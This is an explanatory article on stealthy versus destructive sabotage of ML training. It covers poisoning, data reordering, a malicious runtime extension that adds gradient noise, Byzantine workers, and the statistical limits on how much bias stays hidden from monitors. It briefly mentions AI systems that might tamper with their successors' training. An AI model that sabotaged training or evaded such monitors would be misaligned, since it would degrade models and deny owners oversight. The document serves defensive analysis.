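# Stealthy versus destructive tampering with machine learning training

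## What can be tampered with in training, and the choice an attacker faces

Training a machine learning model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that turn an input into an output, in many thousands of small steps until the model does its task well. Someone who can interfere with those steps can make the model worse. Destructive tampering stops the run or leaves the model plainly unusable. Stealthy tampering lowers the model's accuracy by an amount the attacker hopes will pass for ordinary variation.

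Each option has a drawback for the attacker. When destructive tampering ruins a model, the owner notices, looks for the cause and restarts training from a saved copy. Subtle tampering does less harm on any given day, but the weakened model may stay in use for months because nobody has a reason to investigate. The effect of tampering therefore depends on how much damage an attacker can do before someone notices, and how much of it the owner can undo.

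### One step of training

A training program repeats one short cycle. It draws a batch, a small group of examples from the dataset, and runs the model on it. It then computes the loss, a single number that grows as the model's answers get worse. Working backwards through the model, it computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Last, a routine known as the optimizer moves every weight a little way in the direction that lowers the loss. In the simplest method, stochastic gradient descent, the update is

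$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

where $\theta_t$ stands for all the weights at step $t$, $g_t$ for the gradient on that step's batch, and $\eta$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the move.

Developers of large language models mostly use a more elaborate optimizer such as Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients for every weight and uses them to scale each update. These averages are the optimizer state, and they take up more room than the model. For a language model with 13 billion weights, *DataStates-LLM* (Maurya, Rafique and colleagues, 2026) reports 25 gigabytes of weights and 148 gigabytes of optimizer state. Part of the latter is a second, more precise copy of the weights, which *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) counts as optimizer information. According to the same paper, a run also carries its position in the data, the state of the random-number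 generator, the step count and the learning-rate schedule from one step to the next. The training state consists of these items, the weights and the optimizer state.

The program periodically saves the training state to storage as a checkpoint. If a machine fails, the run resumes from the latest one. Engineers can also deliberately return to an earlier checkpoint and discard the work since, which is called a rollback. Maurya and colleagues describe rollback as the most workable answer to sudden jumps in the loss. *Goku* (2025), a paper on video-generation models, lists malicious attacks among the problems that saved states help engineers debug. But a corrupted checkpoint can also carry damage into later jobs that load it, and there can be many of them. Over six months on one industrial platform, Wan and colleagues counted 13,080 times engineers had to rearrange a checkpoint for a later stage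 of training, and 19,844 times they had to do so for evaluation.

### Who can reach what

| Stage | What someone could alter | Who could reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Batch | Examples, labels, or the order in which examples arrive | Data suppliers, authors of data-loading software, insiders |
| Loss and gradient | The computed numbers, before the optimizer reads them | Participants in distributed training, authors of software dependencies, insiders; faulty or attacked hardware |
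| Optimizer update | Weights, running averages, learning rate | Authors of software dependencies, insiders; faulty or attacked hardware |
| Checkpoint | Any saved part of the training state | Insiders, intruders with access to storage, authors of the software that writes the file |

Data suppliers have the easiest access to training and the least control over it. Many owners run their own training but collect data from outside, according to *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022). The paper surveys poisoning, which is tampering through the training data or through updates that participants send in. An outsider who plants bad examples on the public internet cannot know whether they will survive the owner's filters. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, calls this approach "spray and pray". *Wild Patterns Reloaded*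 also covers owners who hand all of their training to an outside firm. That firm controls every row of the table, but the owner can still test the delivered model on examples the firm has never seen, and so would notice gross damage.

In federated learning, many participants train on their own data and send updates to a server that combines them. A dishonest participant can send a false update without using its data. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, lists this in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. The taxonomy also includes attackers who change source code, including code in the random-number generator or a third-party library.

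*(A)iSpy* (Rahaman, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the library route with a malicious extension for ONNX Runtime, an open-source engine for training and running models. Extensions of this kind exist to speed up computation, so the engine lets them read and write gradients and weights directly. Package signing offers little protection, because a signature proves who published the code and that nobody has changed it since, but not what the code does to those gradients and weights.

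Insiders can reach every stage of training and know which checks the company runs. ByteDance dismissed an intern in 2024 for interfering with model training. Banerjee and Aarne rate states as the most likely attackers on the integrity of advanced AI systems, with insiders and terrorist groups moderately likely, and they note that a state may recruit an insider. They also name AI systems that might tamper with the training of their successors. They rank criminals low because degrading a model makes them little money. These rankings are judgements about motive rather than counts of incidents, and they cover hidden behaviour as well as lost accuracy. Motive also affects whether an attacker chooses to wreck a model or weaken it. A government that fears exposure has reason to prefer slow damage, while an employee with a grievance may not care about being discovered.

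Even without an attacker, a defective chip can return a wrong result without raising an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. The wrong result enters the training run at the same points as a malicious one would. Attackers can also cause such faults deliberately. In a Rowhammer attack, for instance, they access one part of a memory chip so often that bits flip in the neighbouring part, though they have limited control over which bits.

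### A ruined model and a slightly weak one

Rahaman and colleagues used their extension for both kinds of damage. In the destructive version, the extension ranks the model's weights during the last part of training by how much the loss depends on them. Once the model is in service, the extension reverses the sign of a very small number of the most important weights. This reduced the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier with more than 20 million weights, from 89.0% to 0.5% on ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 categories. Random guessing would score 0.1%. Because the damage happens after training, an owner who kept a clean checkpoint elsewhere loses the service but doesn't have to repeat the training.

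In the stealthy version, the extension adds random noise to the gradients late in the run. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 categories, a ResNet-18 reached 76.0% accuracy, compared with 77.8% in untampered runs, and a ResNet-50 reached 75.8%, compared with 78.1%. Across nine pairs of model and dataset, the average drop in accuracy was 1.4 percentage points, and the smallest was a negligible 0.1.

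The paper argues that such losses fall within run-to-run variation, the spread among honest runs that differ only in their random seed. Its CIFAR-100 results don't support this. The honest ResNets trained on that dataset varied by 0.1 to 0.3 points over three seeds, so an owner with a few honest runs of the same set-up would have noticed that something was wrong. The attack would go unnoticed by an owner with no runs to compare, which is usually the case for very large models because few developers pay for the same run twice.

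The two kinds of attack also cause different losses. Wrecking a run loses the work done since the last good checkpoint and the time it takes to find the cause. Operators of large runs already restart often. Maurya and colleagues cite the training of Llama 3 405B, Meta's largest model of that family, which occupied 16,000 processors for 54 days and failed every 2.8 hours, or about 460 times in total. One more failure, malicious or not, changes little unless it also destroys the checkpoints. If tampering instead makes a run of that size finish two points low, the owner has used about 21 million processor-hours to produce a weaker model.

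Then the owner has to explain the result. Rahaman and colleagues expect the owner to blame "bad hyperparameters", the settings such as learning rate that developers choose by trial and error, or an unlucky start. Searching for better settings takes more computing, which they estimate at up to 20 days of processor time for a 7-billion-weight language model. Worse, the owner may draw a false conclusion. In the CIFAR-100 runs, the untampered ResNet-50 scored 0.3 points higher than the untampered ResNet-18. If an attacker had tampered with only the ResNet-50, the smaller network would have scored two points higher, and a team comparing them would have had good reason to drop the larger design.

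The same paper says that this is often more damaging than total failure, but it gives no measurements. The claim can't be true in general, because a photo-sorting service can live with a two-point loss far more easily than with a week offline. It is more plausible for research groups, whose product is the comparison.

### Lowering accuracy and planting a backdoor

Banerjee and Aarne call both of these attacks model sabotage, meaning that the attacker degrades what the model can do. They distinguish this from model subversion, in which the attacker builds in behaviour that serves the attacker's own ends. The most common form of subversion is the backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen input triggers while the model's ordinary accuracy stays intact. NIST makes the same distinction by classifying general loss of accuracy under "availability" and backdoors under "integrity", while Cinà and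 colleagues use the terms indiscriminate and backdoor poisoning.

The distinction matters because the two kinds of attacker want different results on the owner's tests. Someone who plants a backdoor wants the owner to deploy the model, and a good test score makes that more likely. For a saboteur, the lower score is the harm, or is very close to it, so doing more damage also gives the owner more evidence of tampering. Mathematicians can make this link between damage and evidence exact in some settings. The link is also why Banerjee and Aarne consider sabotage relatively easy to detect.

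In a separate post, however, Banerjee notes that an attack could hurt a model's real-world work without changing its benchmark results, and that even a visible drop may be hard to trace to a cause. Rahaman and colleagues produced hidden harm on a small scale. Their extension relabelled one cluster of similar images during training. The finished models misclassified at least 95% of that cluster, but accuracy on everything else barely changed, so an owner who checked only average accuracy would miss the harm.

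### Where tampering shows

An owner can catch tampering in the inputs to a run (the data, the code, the machines), in the signals the program records during training (loss, gradient size, accuracy), or in the finished model. A monitor is an automatic check on any of these, such as an alarm that goes off when the loss jumps. An attack that leaves no trace in one of these places may be obvious in another.

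Changing the order of the data is a clean example. In theory a training program draws examples at random, but few owners check that it does. Suppose a run starts from weights $\theta$ and takes two steps, on batch 1 and then on batch 2. To a close approximation it ends at

$$\theta - \eta\,(g_1 + g_2) + \eta^2 H_2\, g_1$$

where $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two batches at the starting weights and $H_2$ describes how the gradient of batch 2 changes as the weights move. Swap the batches and the middle term stays the same, but the last becomes $\eta^2 H_1\, g_2$. The difference is small for one pair. Over a whole pass through the data it builds up across every pair of batches, and an attacker who picks the order can push it in a harmful direction.

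In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tampered with training by changing only the order of the data, using genuine images and correct labels. When they reordered whole batches of CIFAR-100, accuracy on the training images stayed at 100%, as in an honest run, while accuracy on unseen test images fell from 75.6% to between 51% and 54%. Neither an audit of the dataset nor the training accuracy would have revealed the attack, but a single test on held-back images would. When they also regrouped the examples within batches, the test accuracy of image models fell to near guessing, and on CIFAR-10, a related dataset with ten categories, training accuracy collapsed too. The method doesn't always work. On a collection of news texts, reordering whole batches changed test accuracy by less than one percentage point.

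A smaller recent experiment comes closer to the stealthy end. *Let the Neurons Die* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) moved 100 chosen images to the front of MNIST's 60,000 handwritten digits, and accuracy after five passes was 95.0% instead of 95.9%. However, each condition was run only once, and placing 20 images first reduced accuracy more than placing 50, so the random seed could account for much of the gap. The paper's other attack had an effect that is harder to attribute to chance. It added 200 synthetic images under a single digit's label, and most of the resulting models ended at 86% to 88% accuracy. Unlike reordering, this attack adds images that an auditor could find, though they make up only about one in 300. Adding ten times as many images, spread over all the digits, did less harm in the end because those models recovered to nearly normal accuracy within the five passes.

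Rahaman and colleagues' malicious extension leaves the data clean and puts the fault in software that neither data auditors nor model auditors check. Five malware scanners failed to flag it. Its gradient noise caused no jump in the loss, but accuracy levelled off lower than it should have. This result limits Banerjee and Aarne's argument that direct tampering with weights is a minor threat because random changes make the loss rise sharply compared with earlier checkpoints. They are probably right about crude changes, but small amounts of noise added through the gradients late in the run cause no such jump.

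The owner also cannot use the standard check for altered files, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with a trusted reference. Training changes the weights at every step, so there is no fixed reference, as Banerjee and Aarne point out. Saving the full state after each step would help investigators trace tampering, but for the 13-billion-weight model above, 100,000 steps would fill about 17 petabytes. In practice, owners keep occasional checkpoints and a log of the loss. These records help only if someone checks them, and Banerjee suspects that developers in a hurry may not.

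## How much damage can stay hidden: the mathematical limits

Training is noisy even without tampering, so a small enough change will go undetected even if the owner applies the best possible statistical test to every number a monitor records. Statisticians can calculate how small the change has to be, and the answer depends heavily on what the monitor records.

### The square-root limit

A monitor records one number at every training step, such as the gradient's component along a fixed direction. In an honest run, this number fluctuates around a known average with standard deviation $\sigma$ because each batch holds different examples. An attacker adds a small bias $b$ to it at each of $n$ steps, and the owner has to decide from the $n$ readings whether the run was honest. Let $\alpha$ be the probability of a false alarm in an honest run, and $\beta$ the probability of missing a tampered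 one. A monitor is useful only if $\alpha + \beta < 1$. The sum is exactly 1 for a monitor that never raises an alarm ($\alpha = 0$, $\beta = 1$) and for one that raises an alarm at random half the time ($\alpha = \beta = ½$).

The lowest sum that any test can reach is 1 minus the total variation distance between honest and tampered readings. This distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two cases give to the same event, and it is awkward to compute over many steps. Pinsker's inequality says that it is at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities of a set of readings. $D$ is easier to work with because independent steps simply add to it. If the noise follows a normal distribution, a shift of $b$ adds $b^2/(2\sigma^2)$ per step, so

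$$D = \frac{n b^2}{2\sigma^2}, \qquad \alpha + \beta \;\ge\; 1 - \sqrt{\frac{D}{2}} \;=\; 1 - \frac{b\sqrt{n}}{2\sigma}$$

In *Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (2012), Bash, Goeckel and Towsley used the same steps to work out how much a radio operator can transmit unnoticed.

Suppose the attacker wants the two error probabilities to add up to at least 0.9, which leaves the owner barely better off than guessing. In a run of 10,000 steps, the inequality guarantees this as long as the per-step bias $b$ is at most $0.002\sigma$. At that limit, the bias adds up to $20\sigma$ over the whole run. This is a fifth of the typical random variation in the sum of an honest run, which is $\sigma\sqrt{n} = 100\sigma$ because the fluctuations partly cancel. Pinsker's inequality is a little loose, and an exact calculation for normal noise raises the limit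 on the total bias to about $25\sigma$. A total bias of $330\sigma$ would let the owner hold both error probabilities at 5%.

Since $b$ can be at most $0.2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, the largest total push that can stay hidden, $nb$, grows as $\sqrt{n}$. In a run a hundred times as long, the attacker can hide ten times the total push, but the bias at each step has to be ten times smaller. The limit covers the whole run and doesn't reset each day. *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection* (2015) makes the same point about radio, where repeating a hidden message raises the chance of detection. The limit also depends on how the attacker spreads the bias, because the squares of the individual pushes add up in $D$. Concentrating the bias in one step would hide only $0.2\sigma$, a hundredth of what an even spread over 10,000 steps allows.

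The owner can test for tampering while the run is still in progress. *Deception in Linear-Quadratic Control* (2026) defines a sequential probability ratio test, in which the owner computes after each reading how many times more probable the readings so far are if the run was tampered with than if it was honest. The owner raises the alarm if this ratio passes an upper limit, clears the run if it drops below a lower one, and otherwise takes another reading. With $b = 0.002\sigma$, tampering raises the logarithm of the ratio by an average of two millionths per step, so after 10,000 steps the ratio has typically risen by 2%.

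If tampering may start at any moment, engineers often use an alarm called CuSum, which keeps a running total of the evidence and resets to zero whenever the total would turn negative. The owner sets its sensitivity by choosing $\gamma$, the average time between false alarms. According to *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2025), an attacker does the most total damage with a drift proportional to $1/\sqrt{\gamma}$. A drift that weak lasts for a time of order $\gamma$ before the alarm sounds, so its accumulated effect is of order $\sqrt{\gamma}$, which grows as the owner makes false alarms rarer.

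These limits assume independent readings. Readings that resemble their neighbours carry less information. If the correlation between each reading and the next is 0.9 and fades geometrically after that, 10,000 readings carry about as much information as 530 independent ones, and the push that can stay hidden grows from $20\sigma$ to about $87\sigma$. Dependence can also help the owner. When a program uses every example in a shuffled dataset exactly once per pass, much of the ordinary fluctuation cancels by the end of the pass, which makes a steady bias easier to detect.

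### From a hidden push to a worse model

A push on the gradient matters only through what it does to the weights. Late in training, one can picture the loss along one direction as a valley with curvature $\mu$, where standing a distance $x$ from the bottom costs $\mu x^2/2$. A constant bias $b$ moves the weights up the side until the slope cancels the bias. That happens at a distance $b/\mu$, where the loss is higher by $b^2/(2\mu)$. Each step gives the owner evidence of $b^2/(2\sigma^2)$, so

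$$\text{increase in loss} = \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu} \times \frac{D}{n}$$

In this simple case, the harm is proportional to the evidence per step. For the 10,000-step run above, the harm is two millionths of $\sigma^2/\mu$. A flatter valley allows more harm if the run lasts long enough for the weights to drift that far.

The valley example also weakens the assumption that the owner knows what average to expect. Once the weights have settled on the slope, the true gradient and the bias cancel, so the tampered gradient averages zero, as the gradient does in an honest run that has reached the bottom. An owner who averaged the logged gradients would find nothing wrong. To find the bias, the owner needs a gradient computed somewhere the attacker doesn't control, such as on a second machine that recomputes a sample of the batches.

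### Monitors that record only a summary

The analysis so far assumes that the owner knows which direction to watch. In practice, the attacker can choose among billions of directions, so a typical monitor records only the overall length (or norm) of the gradient. This lets the attacker hide far more tampering.

Let the gradient have $d$ independent coordinates, each with honest noise $\sigma$. Its squared length averages $d\sigma^2$ and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2d}\,\sigma^2$. A push of size $a$ in any one direction raises the average by $a^2$. To move the monitor by one standard deviation, the attacker therefore needs

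$$a = (2d)^{1/4}\,\sigma$$

For a model with a billion weights, this is about $211\sigma$ in a single step. Anyone measuring along the direction of the push would easily see it, but it is only 0.7% of the typical length of the noise, which is about $31{,}600\sigma$. Checking each coordinate separately doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can spread the push evenly over all of them. Each coordinate then changes by less than $0.01\sigma$, while noise alone makes the largest of a billion readings about $6\sigma$.

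The owner can detect tampering better by keeping more than the latest reading. The table gives the push that moves each kind of monitor by one standard deviation, assuming a billion weights, 10,000 steps and a push that always points the same way. At that level, the lowest achievable sum of the probabilities of a false alarm and of missed tampering is about 0.62.

| What the owner computes | Push per step | Total push |
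|---|---|---|
| Average component along the attacked direction | $0.01\sigma$ | $100\sigma$ |
| Length of the gradient after averaging it over all steps | $2.1\sigma$ | $21{,}000\sigma$ |
| Average of the squared lengths at each step | $21\sigma$ | $211{,}000\sigma$ |
| Squared length at each step, judged alone | $211\sigma$ | $2{,}100{,}000\sigma$ |

Averaging the whole gradient across steps requires storing one extra number per weight, and it cuts the total push an attacker can hide by a factor of 100 compared with judging each step alone. The attacker can still hide 210 times as much as if the defender monitored the right direction. The coordinates of real gradients are correlated, so the effective $d$ is smaller than the number of weights, but this changes the result little because it depends on the fourth root of $d$. If the effective $d$ were a million, the single-step push would still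 be $38\sigma$.

### Why the square root turns up elsewhere

The square-root limit was established in radio communication before researchers applied it to training. Bash and colleagues consider a sender, a receiver and a warden who listens to the same noisy channel. They prove that the sender can pass a number of bits proportional to $\sqrt{n}$ in $n$ uses of the channel while keeping the warden's error sum near 1. If the sender attempts more than that, either the warden detects the transmission or the receiver can't decode it. To prove this second result, they give the warden only a power meter, which follows the same algebra as the gradient's squared length.

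The sender can use larger symbols than a constant bias would allow, because the warden doesn't know whether the next symbol will be positive or negative. With 10,000 uses and an error sum of 0.9, the symbols can be about $0.053\sigma$ under the proof, compared with $0.002\sigma$ for the bias. But symbols with random signs mostly cancel, so their sum would typically reach only about $5\sigma$. An attacker who wants to push weights in one direction therefore does better with the smaller, steady bias.

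The square root arises because, for small changes, the divergence between probability distributions grows with the square of the change. This is true for any noise distribution that varies smoothly. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, extend the law to noise that isn't normally distributed. *Fundamental Scaling Laws of Covert Communication in the Presence of Block Fading* (2024) finds that it also holds when the quality of the channel varies from block to block. The law has exceptions. *Low Probability of Detection Communication* (2019), a survey, describes channels that carry messages in the timing of packets, where a sender with a long enough secret key can hide a constant number of bits per use.

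*Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) points out that hiding is impossible if the warden's channel has no noise. The equivalent in training is an owner who can repeat part of the run from a clean checkpoint, with the same data and random seeds, and get identical numbers. For that owner, $\sigma$ is zero, and any difference between the original and the repeat is evidence of a fault or an attack.

### Stealth as a rate

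Control engineers have studied a problem closer to sabotage, in which an attacker tries to make a machine perform worse. *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems* (Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta, 2017) considers a controller that steers a machine over a network and receives noisy measurements in return. An attacker replaces the controller's commands. The controller predicts each measurement with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden state from noisy readings. The damage is the extra squared error in these predictions, divided by their ordinary variance.

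Bai and colleagues call an attack strictly stealthy if no test can detect it better than guessing. They call it $\epsilon$-stealthy if an owner who keeps the probability of a miss below a fixed level cannot make the false-alarm probability fall faster than $e^{-\epsilon k}$ as the number of steps $k$ grows. In effect, $\epsilon$ caps the divergence per step. An $\epsilon$-stealthy attack can still be detected eventually. If the attack reaches the cap at $\epsilon = 0.01$, the owner can bring the false-alarm probability down to roughly $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, after a thousand steps.

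For a system with one measured output, the damage is at most $s$, where $s$ solves

$$s - \ln(1+s) = 2\epsilon$$

With several outputs, the owner divides $\epsilon$ by the number of outputs, solves for $s$ and multiplies the result by that number. At $\epsilon = 0$ the only solution is $s = 0$, so a strictly stealthy attack does no damage. At $\epsilon = 0.01$ the prediction error can rise by 0.21 units. For small $\epsilon$ the damage is close to $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so a given increase in tolerated evidence allows the most extra damage when $\epsilon$ is near zero. For large $\epsilon$ the damage grows linearly.

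This agrees with the earlier results. If the attacker spreads a total divergence of 0.02 over 10,000 steps, $\epsilon$ is two millionths and the damage is about 0.0028 per step. That is also the power, in units of $\sigma^2$, that a sender can use under Bash and colleagues' proof. The damage over the whole run is about 28 units, and for a fixed total divergence it grows as $\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of steps.

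The bound is attainable in systems where the commands can produce any pattern of measurements. The optimal attack makes the prediction errors slightly larger but keeps them independent of each other, because a pattern between successive errors would be further evidence of tampering. An attacker who knows how the system works needs only the commands the controller meant to send, and gains nothing from also knowing the machine's actual state. These results hold for linear systems whose properties stay fixed over time. A neural network in training is neither linear nor fixed, so the formula is only a guide to how damage trades off against stealth, and can't be used to calculate a limit for a real run.

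### False updates from a minority of workers

In distributed training, a defender can compare each worker's gradient with the others', which is not possible with a single log. Each worker sends its gradient to a server, which normally averages them. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and one enormous update would ruin a plain average. Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule, such as the median, that limits a minority's influence. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) study how much harm a fraction $\delta$ of Byzantine workers can still do. The variance of an honest worker's whole gradient, summed over all coordinates, is written $\sigma^2$.

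Some error is unavoidable within one round. Suppose every honest worker reports zero and the attackers, a fraction $\delta$ of the total, report $\sigma/\sqrt{\delta}$. The server would receive the same numbers if every worker were honest and a fraction $\delta$ had drawn rare, informative batches that produced that large value. The correct answer is zero in the first case and $\sqrt{\delta}\,\sigma$ in the second, so any rule the server uses must be wrong by at least half that difference in one of them. The squared error is therefore at least of order $\delta\sigma^2$. With 10% attackers, the two answers are about $0.3\sigma$ apart, and adding workers doesn't bring them closer if that percentage stays the same. This is the worst case over all noise with a given variance. If the owner knew that honest noise was normally distributed, such extreme reports would expose the attackers.

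The dilemma also arises without an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues trained on a version of MNIST in which each digit was half as common as the one before. Rules based on the median reached only 75% accuracy, the combined share of the two most common digits, because they discarded the honest gradients from the other digits.

The attackers can push in the same direction every round, so the errors they cause need not average out. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that for any method that treats each round independently, there are problems on which the final loss stays above the optimum by an amount of order $\delta\sigma^2/\mu$, however long the method runs, provided there are enough workers. This is the same as the earlier valley calculation, with $b^2$ of order $\delta\sigma^2$. The result covers the median and nearly all the other popular rules.

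The server can detect a steady push more easily if it takes the past into account, because honest fluctuations cancel over time. Karimireddy and colleagues have every worker send a running average of its recent gradients. If the average covers a hundred steps, the honest spread shrinks tenfold while a constant bias keeps its full size, so the robust rule can distinguish the bias and limit it. When all workers also draw on the same data, the error bound falls towards zero as the run gets longer. An error of order $\delta\sigma^2$ is therefore unavoidable only for methods without memory.

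A server can also keep a running total for each worker, as in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2018). If individual errors are at most 1, an honest worker's average over $T$ steps should lie within about $1/\sqrt{T}$ of the true value. The server can safely expel a worker whose average falls outside that range, but a worker with a smaller bias may remain. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (2024) gives an explicit bound. If no single error exceeds $M$, the sum of $T$ honest errors stays below $M\sqrt{2T\ln(2/p)}$ with probability at least $1-p$. Over 10,000 rounds, with a 1% risk of expelling an honest worker, the threshold is $326M$. A worker with a constant bias well above $0.033M$ per round would exceed it.

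Memory is useful only if each worker keeps the same identity from one round to the next. If a different group can be Byzantine in every round, the lower bound for forgetful methods applies to all methods. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest registering participants in advance, which is easy in a company's own data centre but harder with millions of phones.

Memory also fails when honest workers have different data. In a companion paper, *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) prove that an error of order $\delta\zeta^2$ remains for any algorithm and any length of run, even if the gradients contain no random noise. Here $\zeta^2$ is the average squared difference between one honest worker's true gradient and the average across all honest workers. A hospital with unusual patients sends odd updates in every round, and so does an attacker,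 so a longer record doesn't help a defender tell them apart. Attackers can exploit this by copying one unusual honest worker.

The same paper offers two ways to reduce the problem. The first, bucketing, averages the updates in small random groups before applying a robust rule, so that the rule's inputs differ less. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) objects that this gives no worst-case guarantee, because groups of two double the share of corrupted inputs if every attacker lands in a different group. The second applies to models with enough weights to fit everybody's data at once. Such a model has a point where all honest gradients are zero, and the honest workers agree more closely as training approaches it. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that training can then reach the optimum despite the attackers, if the workers' differences shrink fast enough relative to $\delta$. They regard this as the usual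 situation in deep learning. It is less certain for large language models, which often see most of their data only once and never fit it exactly.

### Directions the monitor misses

These limits apply only to tampering that affects something the owner measures. Bai and colleagues assume that every command that moves the machine also affects the measurements. In training, an attacker can change a model in many ways without affecting the measurements. An owner who logged only training accuracy would have seen no trace of the batch reordering by Shumailov and colleagues, so no square-root limit would have applied to it.

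The size of a push in $\sigma$ does not determine how much accuracy the model loses. A push of $20\sigma$ may hardly affect the model's answers, or it may lie along a direction where even a small change is ruinous, as with the few weights whose signs Rahaman and colleagues reversed. An attacker who can read the gradients can look for sensitive directions, whereas a monitor of overall length gives all directions equal weight. Converting a hidden push into percentage points of accuracy requires measurements of the model, including how much accuracy varies between honest runs.

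The calculations also assume that the attacker knows how noisy honest runs are. Bash and colleagues show that a sender who has no lower bound on the warden's noise is limited to less than order $\sqrt{n}$ bits. An outsider who plants bad data is in a similar position, though an insider usually isn't. The owner can make the attacker's task harder by changing the checks. *Countering Adaptive Network Covert Communication with Dynamic Wardens* (2021) describes network filters whose rules change over time, which disrupts senders who have adapted to the old ones. In training, the owner could secretly change which directions the monitor watches. The directions that most affect accuracy would be better choices than random ones, because an attacker who avoids them also gives up much of the damage. Watching random directions would achieve little, since with a billion weights a random direction typically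 contains about one part in 31,600 of any given push.

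## How monitoring and backups change the attacker's best choice

An attacker who knows roughly how much damage goes unnoticed still has to decide how much to do. A small calculation shows which amount best balances damage against the risk of detection, and how monitors and backups change that amount.

### A model of the choice

Suppose tampering lowers accuracy by $d$ percentage points and the owner detects it with probability $p(d)$, which rises with $d$. Undetected tampering costs the owner $d$. If the owner detects it, a rollback restores the accuracy at a cost $R$. This is the time and computing lost, converted into the number of points the owner would give up to avoid losing them. An attacker who wants to do as much harm as possible maximises the expected loss

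$$L(d) = \bigl(1-p(d)\bigr)\,d + p(d)\,R = R + \bigl(1-p(d)\bigr)(d-R)$$

For illustration, let $p(d) = \Phi((d-2)/0.5)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and let $R = 0.5$. This owner notices a one-point loss about one time in 44, a two-point loss half the time, and a three-point loss almost always. (A real owner would have to estimate the curve from run-to-run variation.) The owner then loses an average of 0.99 from a one-point attack, 1.25 from a two-point attack, and only 0.56 from a three-point attack. The attacker does best at about 1.7 points, where the owner loses about 1.37 on average and detects the attack about one time in four.

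Wrecking the model might take off 60 points, but the owner is certain to notice and roll back, losing only 0.5 points. The stealthy attack therefore does nearly three times as much harm. In the second form of the formula, its advantage over wrecking is $(1-p(d))(d-R)$, so stealth is the better choice whenever the attacker can take more than $R$ with a fair chance of escaping. If a rollback lost the owner three points instead of half a point, the advantage would almost vanish, because the attacker would have to take more than three points and this owner nearly always notices losses that large.

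Better backups do little against the stealthy attack. Even if rolling back caused the owner no loss, the attacker's best result would fall only from 1.37 to 1.26. If the owner instead halved both the threshold and the spread of the detection curve, to 1 and 0.25, the attacker's best result would fall to 0.76.

Without backups, the owner can't undo any damage, so the loss is the same whether or not anyone detects it, and a wrecked model means the full 60-point loss. Without monitors, the owner still hears from users when the model becomes bad enough. For cases without monitors, we assume that users notice a ten-point loss half the time, with a spread of 2.5 points.

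| The owner has | Cost of stealthy tampering | Cost of wrecking | Attacker's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and backups | 1.37 (at $d \approx 1.7$) | 0.5 | Stealth |
| Monitoring only | 1.7 (at the same $d$) | 60 | Wrecking |
| Backups only | 6.4 (at $d \approx 7.8$) | 0.5 | Stealth |
| Neither | 7.8 (at the same $d$) | 60 | Wrecking |

In this model, backups determine whether a stealthy or a destructive attack works better for the attacker, and monitoring limits the damage a stealthy attack can do. The table understates the value of monitoring without backups, because an alarm lets the owner stop spending money on a ruined run. The owner could also retrain from the beginning, losing the cost of a whole run instead of 60 points.

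So far, the attacker has lost nothing by being caught. Suppose instead that detection sets the attacker back by the equivalent of five points, as it might for a government that fears exposure. The best attack then shrinks to about 1.1 points, with a 4% risk of detection, and wrecking leaves the attacker clearly worse off than not attacking.

### How often to save

$R$ depends on how much work a rollback throws away, and so on how often the owner saves. Each checkpoint takes a time $C$ in which the machines do no useful work. If the run saves every $T$ hours, saving uses a fraction $C/T$ of the time. Crashes that arrive at random at a rate $\lambda$ each destroy half an interval on average, which wastes a further $\lambda T/2$. The sum is smallest at

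$$T = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\lambda}}$$

Young derived this formula in 1974, and Daly later refined it. *Checkmate* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) estimates both kinds of waste for Meta's training of Llama 3 405B. With conventional methods, saving at every step would have slowed each step by 28%. Saving every 30 minutes would have wasted 1.7 million GPU-hours over the run, or about 4,096 for each failure. The best interval, every 32 steps, would still have wasted more than 300,000 GPU-hours.

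An owner learns of a crash at once, but has to look for a silent error. In the simplest scheme, the owner checks the training state at the end of each period, at a cost $V$, and saves it only if it passes. If it fails, the owner repeats the whole period instead of half of it on average. The waste is then $(V+C)/T + \lambda T$, and Aupy, Benoit and colleagues (2017), in *Coping with silent errors in HPC applications*, give the best period and the waste that remains as

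$$T = \sqrt{\frac{V+C}{\lambda}}, \qquad \text{waste} \approx 2\sqrt{\lambda\,(V+C)}$$

If checking and saving together take 12 minutes and one error occurs every two weeks, the best period between checkpoints is about 8.2 hours. The run loses about 4.9% of its time, half to checking and saving and half to repeated work. When checks are quick, the owner can add more of them between checkpoints. With three evenly spaced checks per checkpoint, the owner repeats only two thirds of a period on average after an error at a random moment, because the earlier checks catch some errors before the period ends.

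These formulas assume that errors occur at random and at a known rate, and neither assumption holds for an attacker. An attacker who crashes the run just before each save destroys a whole interval of work every time, twice the average loss in Young's formula. The benefit of extra checks disappears too, because the attacker can always wait for the last third of the period.

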